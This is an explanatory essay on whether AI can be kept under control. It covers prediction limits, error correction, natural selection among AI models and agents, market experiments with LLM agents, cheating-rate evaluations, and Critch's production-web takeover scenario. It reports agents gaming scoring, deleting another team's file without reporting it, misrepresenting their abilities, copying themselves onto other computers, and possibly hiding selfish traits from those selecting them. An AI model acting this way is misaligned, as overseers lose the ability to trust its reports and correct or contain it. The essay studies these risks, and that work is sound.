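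*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims that every neural network capable of useful work contains some uncontrollable behaviour that no training can remove. It argues this partly on the grounds that such networks must be able to represent almost any function, including functions dense with singularities (points where a function behaves irregularly). However, a network that can represent a badly behaved function need not have learned one. Even if it has, an irregular output endangers people only if it affects something they need.

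### How far ahead a controller can see

Petillo supports step 5 by contrasting two physical systems. The molecules of a gas in a closed container move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors can grow exponentially until forecasts of their motion are useless. Petillo asks which kind of system an AI acting on the whole world would face.

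In a chaotic system, a small initial error grows roughly in proportion to *e*^(*λt*), where *t* is time and *λ* is the rate of growth. The forecast remains useful until the error reaches whatever the forecaster can tolerate, which gives a horizon of

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only modestly, because its range grows with the logarithm of the precision. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, *λ* would be about 0.35 per day. Instruments 1,000 times more precise would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, and instruments a million times more precise would extend it by about 40.

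No amount of intelligence removes this limit on prediction. Control is less demanding than prediction because a controller can keep measuring and correcting. The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, follows an unstable orbit in which small errors grow. Engineers keep it there by measuring its position and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. They can do this without knowing where it would drift in ten years, because they only need to predict its path until the next correction.

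Feedback fails if the horizon is shorter than the time needed to notice and correct a problem. This is most likely when harm is slow to appear and slow to undo. A factory could release a chemical for 30 years before anyone connected it with an illness, and stopping the release then would not remove the chemical already in the soil.

Some systems are even harder to predict than chaotic ones. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg calls fashion and the stock market "anti-predictable", because the people in them try to escape prediction. A trader who finds a pattern in share prices exploits it until the pattern disappears. AI systems competing with one another would have the same reason to be hard to predict, and a controller could not rely on their errors averaging out as the movements of molecules do.

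Sandberg nevertheless prefers reliability to predictability as a goal. A child cannot predict what a good parent will do in an emergency, but can rely on the parent to try to help. Sandberg's technical example is the internet, whose designers assumed that some machines on it would fail or be malicious, and which keeps working when they do. Likewise, a stock market circuit breaker halts trading after a sharp fall without anyone having to forecast the fall.

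### The hashiness model

Landry's circle has tried to express step 5 mathematically in a toy model. Sandberg outlines the model in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, an appeal for collaborators which mentions that explaining it to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation.

The term "hashiness" comes from hash functions, which scramble an input so thoroughly that changing one bit of it changes about half the bits of the output. Hashiness measures how much a function mixes information in this way. A function that copies its input has very little, because each output bit depends on only one input bit.

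The model represents the AGI and the system meant to keep it aligned as binary functions, which turn one string of zeros and ones into another. These functions vary in hashiness and in circuit complexity, the number of logic gates needed to compute them. Sandberg wants to know the limits to finding a predicate, or yes-or-no test, that the control system could use to keep the AGI's output within the desired set.

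For example, suppose a function takes 20 bits, so it has about a million possible inputs, and any output beginning with 1 is lethal. If the first bit of the output copies the first bit of the input, a controller can prevent every death by checking that input bit. In a very hashy function, lethal and harmless inputs are so mixed together that no simple test separates them.

The controller could still compute the function itself, which is quick because hash functions are easy to run forwards, and block the output if it began with 1. This check fails if the output has to pass through the outside world many times before it kills anyone, because the controller cannot compute the whole world. As with chaos, the model therefore gives most reason to worry about delayed and indirect harm.

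A successful theorem would have to show that above some level of complexity and hashiness, every controller simpler than the AGI eventually lets through effects that people cannot survive. Someone would then have to show that real machinery is that hashy in the ways that affect human bodies, which looks harder. Engineers usually design machines so that small changes have small effects, and some things people need, such as oxygen, are averages over so many molecules that they behave more like gas pressure than like a hash. But there are many ways to kill a human, and some require only a very small amount of a harmful substance.

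Even then, the extinction argument would be incomplete, because a system that cannot be perfectly contained might still never create conditions that kill all organic life. The appeal leaves for later work the claim that uncontained effects would converge on such conditions.

The appeal acknowledges that nobody has yet proved uncontainability in mathematical notation from premises that fit the real world, and promises a draft paper "by April". Horizon Omega's page for the *Limits to Control Workshop* (University of Louisville, 11 to 13 June 2025) listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. The page does not mention hashiness, so this may not be the paper the appeal promised.

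The paper does not seem to have appeared. In May 2026, almost a year after the workshop, the page still marked it as forthcoming. This is weak evidence by itself, because the page also lacked the summaries the organisers had planned to add, so they may have stopped updating it.

In a talk at the workshop, Sandberg asked whether any of the known theoretical limits to control "actually tell us anything". In the podcast, Sandberg was sceptical of proofs that AI will always have some particular flaw, such as making things up. Sandberg thought that such predictions had generally held up badly, and that many came from people who wanted something to be impossible.

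### Whether errors accumulate

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa objected that people and machines in chip factories correct errors before they build up. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* made the same objection more generally, arguing that operators can run a system below capacity and use the spare capacity for backups, so that small errors cancel instead of compounding. They expected a superintelligence to be better at this than people are.

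There is mathematics behind this objection as well. As Sandberg recounts, people told the mathematician John von Neumann that a bigger computer could never work, because its radio valves broke so often that some part of it would always be broken. Von Neumann's answer was to replace each logic gate with three and take a majority vote. If each gate fails independently with probability *p*, and the vote itself is reliable, the trio gives a wrong answer with probability

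3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* at 1%, the trio fails about 0.03% of the time. Grouping three trios in the same way reduces this to about 3 in 10 million. Voting makes failure more likely if *p* is above 50%, and this threshold is lower when the voting parts can also fail. Below the threshold, engineers can make the failure rate as low as they like by adding more parts. Sandberg suspects that AI has a similar threshold and could cross it within a few years, though nobody knows where it is.

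So adding error-prone parts need not make a system less reliable. But von Neumann's method depends on two conditions that self-sufficient machinery might not meet. The failures have to be independent, and three copies of the same program will often make the same mistake. There must also be a known right answer to vote on, as there is for a bit that should be 0 or 1, but not for whether a new coolant will harm people in 50 years.

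Ellen's reply to Kwa uses the second condition. Factories correct faulty chips because somebody tests them. Damage that nobody measures can keep building up, especially once factories no longer depend on living workers.

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) supports both of them. Manufacturers began putting these gases into refrigerators around 1930 because they were neither flammable nor toxic. Nobody was watching for damage to the ozone layer, and two chemists first warned of it in 1974. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987. The harm went unnoticed for more than 40 years, as one would expect from Ellen's reply, but the ozone layer did not stay unmonitored forever. The people who corrected the error also needed the ozone layer, whereas machines would not.

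It might be possible to estimate how much misbehaviour current monitoring misses. EleutherAI, an AI research group, suggests checking old models again with newer tools, which would show how often the original checks missed misbehaviour. It would also indicate how long people take to learn important lessons, and so whether they are likely to learn them before they lose control. The estimate would not include problems that the newer tools also miss.

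### The arithmetic of ruin

How much an uncorrected error matters depends on how likely it is to cause ruin, meaning harm from which humanity cannot recover. If the chance of ruin is 1% in every period, the chance of surviving 100 periods is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 periods it is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

If the chance of ruin instead starts at 1% and halves each period, the risks never add up to more than 2%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. In general, when no single period makes ruin certain, the chance of surviving for ever stays above zero if the sum of all the risks is finite, and falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. The invented cases below assume that each period's risk applies independently to those who survived the last.

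| Chance of ruin in each period | Chance of surviving 100 periods | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | 0 |
| 0.01% every time | 99% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the period (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 95% | 0 |
| 1%, halving each time | 98% | 98% |

The third row is the biggest problem for arguments that rely on unlimited time. Its chance of survival eventually reaches zero, but after a million periods it is still about 87%. A proof that ruin is certain "in the long term" might therefore have no bearing on the hundreds of years that *Limits to Control* means by that phrase in practice. Humanity also faces some risk from asteroids and volcanoes in every century, with or without AI.

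The table can mislead in the other direction. The risk can halve each period only if people or machines keep learning faster than new dangers appear, which is not guaranteed. If the risk doubled each period instead, from 1% to 2% to 4%, the chance of surviving seven periods would be about 18%.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In the reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted, such control would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects gradual development in which people answer each new danger with a countermeasure. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

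Yampolskiy's standard of zero bugs is too strict, because most bugs do not kill anyone, and software full of them runs hospitals and aircraft. The relevant number is the number of unrecoverable bugs. LeCun's confidence depends on that number being close to zero. A long record of recoverable failures cannot establish this, because nobody would survive an unrecoverable failure to record it.

Some error is inevitable, so no one can promise perfect safety. Step 5 needs a stronger claim, such as that a fatal error is inevitable, or that the risk of one stays above a fixed level while controllers learn. None of the theorems proves such a claim. Ellen's main reason for expecting the risk to persist is that selection would favour the effects that controllers fail to correct. This claim about how machines would evolve needs evidence of its own.

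## Whether natural selection would act on AI systems

Ellen expects selection to favour whatever meets machines' physical needs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that selection would be dangerous even without such needs. Competition determines which AI systems people keep and copy, and Hendrycks expects it to reward selfish behaviour. The most influential AI systems would then probably be selfish, even if most developers wanted the opposite.

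Hendrycks thinks natural selection has already acted on the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he writes that platforms refine the algorithms that hold people's attention and discontinue the rest. A platform that refuses to use addictive methods loses users to those that do, so algorithms can become addictive even if no engineer intends it.

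### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions that natural selection requires. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many offspring individuals leave (differential success). None of these conditions requires DNA, so one can check whether an AI model, an agent (a model plus its instructions and tools), or a company that runs agents meets them.

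| | Variation | Inheritance | Differential success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Training data, methods and internal settings differ. | Developers reuse data and methods in the next version. | Customers use some models far more than others, and developers retire old ones. |
| Agents | Instructions, tools and permissions differ. | Owners copy an agent's set-up and edit it. | Owners copy agents that save money and switch off those that don't. |
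| Companies | Some check their AI systems' work closely and others hardly at all. | Managers imitate successful rivals. | Some companies grow and others go bankrupt. |

All three meet the conditions for natural selection, though companies inherit traits imprecisely, since a manager who imitates a rival may copy the wrong thing. Researchers have begun to simulate selection through imitation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each pick a model and a general attitude for it to take, and less successful users imitate more successful ones.

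Dog breeds and most products on sale also meet the conditions, so meeting them proves little by itself. Boudry and Friederich therefore ask how Darwinian a process is, using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A process is more Darwinian if changes are small, if traits pass only from parent to offspring, and if success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. They care most about whether anyone with foresight does the selecting.

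### Why selfish traits might win

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over a job and leaves someone out of work can count as selfish in this sense.

Hendrycks expects such behaviour to spread because constraints remove options. For example, one trading agent might be told never to break the law and another not to get caught. They would act alike on most days, but only the second could commit a profitable crime that nobody would detect. Its owner would then earn more, and other owners would copy the agent.

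Hendrycks also expects selection against AI systems that are easy to turn off. A company can drop a stand-alone scheduling program in an afternoon. But if one AI system runs the company's payroll, stock and customer accounts, the company keeps it because switching it off would stop the business.

Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual biological reasons for it would protect people. Animals help others that can return the favour, and people would have little to offer an AI that did everything better. Animals also help their relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the two animals are, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between an AI and a human *r* is roughly zero, so selection would not favour helping the human unless the cost to the AI were almost zero.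 Two agents running on the same model would be nearly identical, so they might come to help each other at people's expense.

Hendrycks accepts that incentives, built-in consciences and institutions could counteract these selection pressures. Boudry and Friederich point to cases where they did. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for disasters. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

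Boudry and Friederich concede that regulating AI may be harder. Reactors fail in a few ways that engineers understand well, while general-purpose AI could fail in many, and its developers understand little of what happens inside it. How visible the harm is probably matters too. Competition made flying safer but social media more addictive, perhaps because nobody can hide a plane crash, whereas the harm from an addictive algorithm is spread over millions of people and many years.

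### Selection against redesign

Selection is only one of the things that change AI systems. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates it from the others:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a trait, such as the share of tasks on which an agent cheats, and *z̄* is its average across all agents. *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves in the next generation, and *w̄* is its average across all agents. Δ*z̄* is the change in *z̄* from one generation to the next.

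The covariance term, Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*, measures selection. It is positive if agents that cheat more leave more copies. The other term is the average (E) of Δ*z*, the difference between an agent and its copies, weighted by how many copies each agent leaves. For AI, this term includes the effects of copying errors, learning and deliberate redesign, such as retraining a model to cheat less.

Suppose half the agents cheat on 10% of tasks and leave one copy each, while the other half cheat on 30% and leave 1.2 copies on average. Selection alone would raise the average cheating rate from 20% to 20.9%. If developers also made every copy cheat two percentage points less than its parent, the average would fall to 18.9%.

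A similar contest decides what happens to a rare variant. Suppose a variant makes up 0.1% of a population and grows 5% faster per generation than everything else. It starts out outnumbered 999 to 1, and the ratio improves by a factor of 1.05 each generation. It therefore makes up half the population after *n* generations, where 1.05*ⁿ* = 999, so

*n* = ln(999)/ln(1.05) ≈ 142.

If a generation lasts a month, this takes about 12 years. If it lasts a day, it takes less than five months.

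If monitoring removes 6% of the variant's copies each generation, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 each time, so the variant becomes rarer and eventually dies out. The break-even removal rate is about 4.8%. If monitoring removes only 4%, the variant still reaches half the population, but it takes about 870 generations.

Even very imperfect correction can therefore stop a variant from spreading, as long as it removes the variant faster than the variant gains on its rivals. But this helps only against harms that somebody can detect, and Ellen's argument concerns harms that nobody measures.

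Redesign can also make matters worse, as Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show with a simple model. The world is in one of two states, and only individuals that choose the action suited to that state leave offspring. If one state occurs with probability *p*, the population grows fastest when a share *p* of its members choose the matching action. If the share is *f* instead, the growth it loses per generation is

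*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

When *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, the loss is about 0.19, so the population typically grows about 18% less each generation than it could.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways to close this gap: selection among fixed behaviours, learning that offspring inherit, and a search in which agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the agents learn well enough, this search is fastest and selection alone is slowest.

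But the tests may reward the wrong behaviour, for example a share of 0.5 when 0.8 would work best in the real world. Generating more variants then brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its test scores rise. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly. The harm in this case comes from redesign rather than selection, which is the reverse of Hendrycks's worry.

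### Copying without errors

One objection to Hendrycks is that AI systems may lack the variation that natural selection needs. Evolution requires copying that is faithful but not perfect. According to Boudry and Friederich, cells with a nucleus generally make no more than one lasting error per ten billion DNA base pairs copied. Engineers can make digital copying almost free of error by comparing each copied file with the original and discarding any copy that differs by even one bit. Most computer viruses spread without evolving because they have no source of variation.

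This rules out evolution through random errors in a stored file, but AI systems also change through use and by design. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels proposed that AI could soon undergo open-ended evolution. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists the sources of variation they describe: an AI system can pass what it has learned to its successors, developers can merge two models or add modules to them, and a language model can borrow code from public libraries. The researchers compare such borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages.

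Boudry and Friederich think the Darwinian argument is weaker if developers constantly combine features from many lineages or start again from scratch, because lines of descent become tangled and selection has less to act on. This makes AI less like an animal population, but not necessarily safer, because a trick that helped one agent win contracts dishonestly could spread to thousands of unrelated agents within days.

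### Breeding AI, and losing control of it

Wolves became dogs because people chose which animals could breed. Breeders usually killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from reproducing. This selection was severe, yet it made many breeds meek. Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop, release and retire. People built GPT-5, for example, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild.

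In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry also counts evolutionary methods inside AI laboratories as domestication, as long as people set the benchmarks and control reproduction. Lo and Zhao describe one such method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders also make mistakes, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties by reactivating dormant genes.

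Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people breeding AI would make mistakes because they can judge it only by its behaviour, and tests seldom reveal rare failures. For example, if an agent passes 1,000 tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent carrying out a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times daily.

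An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is nearly circular, since an AI would have to be selfish already to want to hide its selfishness. But cheating can spread without that motive. If a test cannot distinguish cheating from success, agents that cheat will pass it and developers will copy them.

Buyers select for safety only when they can see the harm and have a reason to care about it. A company will soon drop an AI debt collector that loses its money, but it may well keep one that frightens people into paying debts they do not owe.

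Domestication would end if AI systems took over their own reproduction. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and have broken into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this copying, but the copying could let evolution begin outside human control. *Getting Back to Nature* describes how farm animals and crops have sometimes gone feral in much the same way. There is no agreed way to tell when AI has reached this point. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds.

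Simulations give some idea of how programs evolve when nobody chooses which ones are copied. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes Tierra, a simulation by the ecologist Tom Ray in which small programs copied themselves imperfectly and competed for memory and processing time. Shorter programs that copied themselves faster took over, and then parasites appeared that used other programs to reproduce. Defences against the parasites evolved next, and later cooperation. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started with a hand-designed program that copied others with occasional errors, and parasites appeared almost immediately.

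Nobody designed those parasites, which supports Hendrycks's argument. But the programs ran in an environment with no customers, regulators or owners to remove them. Boudry and Friederich add that even AI systems beyond human control might plan their own evolution, since a superintelligence would have little reason to leave it to blind selection. The process would then not be Darwinian, but people might be no better off.

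### Experiments with populations of agents

Researchers have recently begun to test these arguments on agents built from language models. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents a difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same unchanging model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were rewritten from those of one of the top five earners.

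Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent writing 309 tokens a round, the average at the start, would lose 209 units each time and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

A neutral version had no money at all, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

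| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. The agents did not know the payment rules and got no feedback, so they could not have planned any of this.

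Survival in the neutral runs did not depend on behaviour, so these runs estimate the part of the Price equation that selection does not explain. Accuracy in them rose from 38% to 67%, perhaps because of rewriting alone, but with only ten runs the rise could be chance. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral result, so selection did affect it.

The experiment answers the copying objection because the agents evolved even though the model never changed. It also shows how selection on one trait can damage another. The market charged only for tokens, but accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right.

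A sceptic could fairly object that Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which nobody minded wrong answers. A customer who checked the sums would have made it something like the other market. The experiment therefore supports Boudry and Friederich's view where buyers check what they get, and Hendrycks's view where they cannot or do not. It provides little evidence of how often each case occurs, because the agents never traded with one another and the researchers tested only one model and one kind of task.

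Results from other experiments also depend on the model and the rules. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving. The better-performing half of each generation survived and gave advice to new agents. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those using GPT-4o. In a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents competing for contracts rewrote their own instructions and won more work by misrepresenting their abilities. Each agent adapted on its own, without selection across a population.

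*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that received no instructions on how to behave. Attacks made up 9–14% of their actions when they competed to survive, even under moderate pressure, but stopped when all of them survived and they competed only to reproduce. The agents were drawing on what their model had learned in training, so this is evidence that competition changes behaviour before any selection occurs.

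### What the cheating rates reveal

Real AI models differ widely in how often they cheat, which is one of the traits Hendrycks worries about. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Cheating included tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

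OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. This nearly 80-fold difference is plenty of variation for selection to act on. Astra's result also suggests that a model can be highly capable without cheating often, and it is what one would expect if developers were selecting against cheating.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. CyberScoop reported that AISI found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and that its researchers suspected training methods were responsible. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's rates for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each: 14.1%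 for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. These rates show no clear trend across versions. AISI and Gray Swan used different tests, so Astra's 0.8% does not establish that OpenAI's models have since improved.

The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported that models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's tests. Anyone can download and modify these models, so their developers have the least control over how they reproduce. InternetUA also mentioned Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Cheating may therefore bring other traits with it, as token use did in the arithmetic market.

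None of these figures measures whether cheating helps a model spread. In the terms of the Price equation, Gray Swan measured *z*, the rate of cheating, but not *w*, the number of copies in use, or Δ*z*, the change from one version to the next. Average cheating could rise even as the best models become more honest, if companies are moving their work to a model that cheats often but has a low price. If customers are leaving such models, selection already favours models that cheat less. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests on successive versions and record how much work each version does.

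## AI-run companies that use up what people need to live

Competition could endanger people even if every AI system worked honestly. In Andrew Critch's story of the production web, automated companies become extremely good at making things, and humanity dies out as a result, although no person or machine intends it. Critch told the story in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the harms AI could do to a whole society by who is accountable for them, and retells the story to illustrate harms for which nobody in particular is accountable.

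### From management software to a closed loop

The two tellings differ slightly. Combined, they run as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly. It soon replaces managers in nearly every industry, including some chief executives.
2. One company develops a version that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Prices fall, and most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.
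3. Automated companies close deals faster than companies with human managers, so they prefer to trade with one another. Companies that insist on keeping people cannot match their prices and fail.
4. Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight start trading with factories whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can keep running without any supplies from outside the group.
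5. Regulators try to audit the companies but find no records that a person could follow. In the 2021 version, the companies have also replaced banks with digital currencies. Lawsuits fail because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers have never had cheaper goods.
6. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities.
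7. The companies no longer need to please anyone, so less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen gradually run out.

In the 2021 version, humans then die out. Critch and Russell allow for other endings. At best, people organise a shutdown and live through decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

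Steps 1 to 3 require little more than ordinary competition. Step 4 is far more demanding because it requires self-sufficient machinery, which does not exist yet. Step 5 assumes that governments let companies trade without readable records, which they do not allow banks to do. Critch and Russell themselves give an example of regulators dealing with a slow, invisible harm. Lead in food can damage people's mental health in small amounts that nobody would notice in a single meal, and food regulators now prevent this.

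They also use two comparisons to explain why people might fail to stop a production web in time. People built the oil industry and now struggle to regulate it, and some ants that feed on acacia trees eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they have to protect the trees to survive. The oil comparison is weaker than it looks, because oil companies have kept their influence partly by selling something that billions of people want. A production web becomes most dangerous after it stops serving its customers, when fewer people would have a reason to defend it.

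Critch's original post also includes a fast version, in which the companies are programs that own digital money and negotiate by email. Within 150 days they have deals with almost every major company. They give away houses, cars and yachts, partly to discourage homeowners from calling for regulation. In the second year, they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five new ones a day.

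Factories could not keep up that last rate for long. If each factory covered one hectare and all of them kept building at that rate, their number would grow sixfold every day and they would cover all the land on Earth in about 13 days. Shortages of metal and electricity would slow them well before that.

### Why it hardly matters who takes each step

Critch wrote several versions of the scenario to show that the details make little difference, and people lose control in all of them. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to avoid losing customers, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

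This is why competition to produce is an agent-agnostic process. Critch's post gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading that person alone.

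Critch describes competition as a control loop. A company that falls behind its rivals loses business until it automates or closes, so the economy keeps moving towards faster production, although nobody chose that target.

Keeping a human in charge of each decision might not help either. In Critch's story of a "flash war", two countries threaten each other with annihilation and build systems to detect an attack. The machines retaliate by themselves in one version, while in the other, officers follow standing orders to retaliate when the machines warn of an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because the danger comes from the threats.

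Critch sees a similar process when people build tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest. People often fix the problems that tight links cause by adding more tight links. For example, a supermarket that runs out of milk might connect its ordering system directly to the dairy's, and then need another system to stop a faulty order from emptying the dairy. This gives companies a reason to keep adding controls even when nobody is attacking them.

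Loyal AI systems might still ruin their owners. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have different owners and an AI that serves those owners perfectly. Each company can earn an extra $1 million a year by draining groundwater, which does $2 million of damage spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000 companies. Each company's owners therefore gain $1 million from their own company's draining and bear only $2,000 of the damage. But if every company does it, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $2 million.

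A loyal AI would drain the water unless it could get the other 999 companies to stop as well. Critch therefore thinks that aligning AI systems with their owners will not be enough, and that societies must also reduce the pressure to compete or find ways to cooperate. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

One reviewer of Critch's post considered it among the most important ever written on AI risk, but was unconvinced by its assumption that companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. Both could slow the shift to AI-run companies. A protected electricity company, for example, might keep human managers for decades after rivals elsewhere had replaced theirs.

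### The objection that loyal companies would protect their owners

In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that Critch's companies fail because of a familiar problem, that their AI systems do not do what their owners want. Paul Christiano made the same objection at length. He agreed that an aligned company would automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would do so for its shareholders, who need food and air. If food and air ran desperately short, an aligned company should work as hard to secure them as it does to secure electricity for its factories.

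Christiano also asked why a loyal AI chief executive would not just meet with the board and explain the danger. Critch replied that it would at first, but the meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to act without them. The AI might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less well, but the board would tell it to carry on anyway. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

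Christiano considered an AI that behaves well only while its owners can check it, and knows that its actions will lead to their deaths, a central example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating numbers close to 1 as 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, while 1 stays 1.

That arithmetic applies only if small faults compound. In Critch's story they can, because the boards have given up the meetings at which directors would have corrected the faults.

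### Whether ruthless companies would win

Critch also argued that companies whose only purpose is to gather more resources tend to outcompete those that spend some on people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if the average owner saved 99% of their income and another saved 95%, the second owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

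A simple model gives an even smaller loss. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owner reinvests, and almost all owners reinvest 99%. When the world's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000, the wealth of an owner who reinvests a share *s* has grown by a factor of 10,000^(*s*/0.99).

| Share of income reinvested | Growth in this owner's wealth | Share of world wealth kept |
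|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

Even an owner who spends half their income ends up about 100 times richer. This supports Christiano, as long as owners keep their property and can buy what they need. But the supply of farmland is fixed. Someone who has 100 times as much money but only 1% of their former share of the world's wealth can afford many more machines, but might not be able to outbid a mining company for a field. People who already own the field are safer, if the law still protects them.

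Critch's reply was more about coordination than saving. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group comes to value efficiency above everything else, but too gradually for its leaders to object. That culture gets ahead, and the other copies its methods to keep up. Christiano asked for a concrete case in which production-minded companies in rival countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves. American manufacturers, for example, would lose money by sharing their methods freely with Chinese ones. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. This shows that such deals are possible, but not that they would favour ruthless companies.

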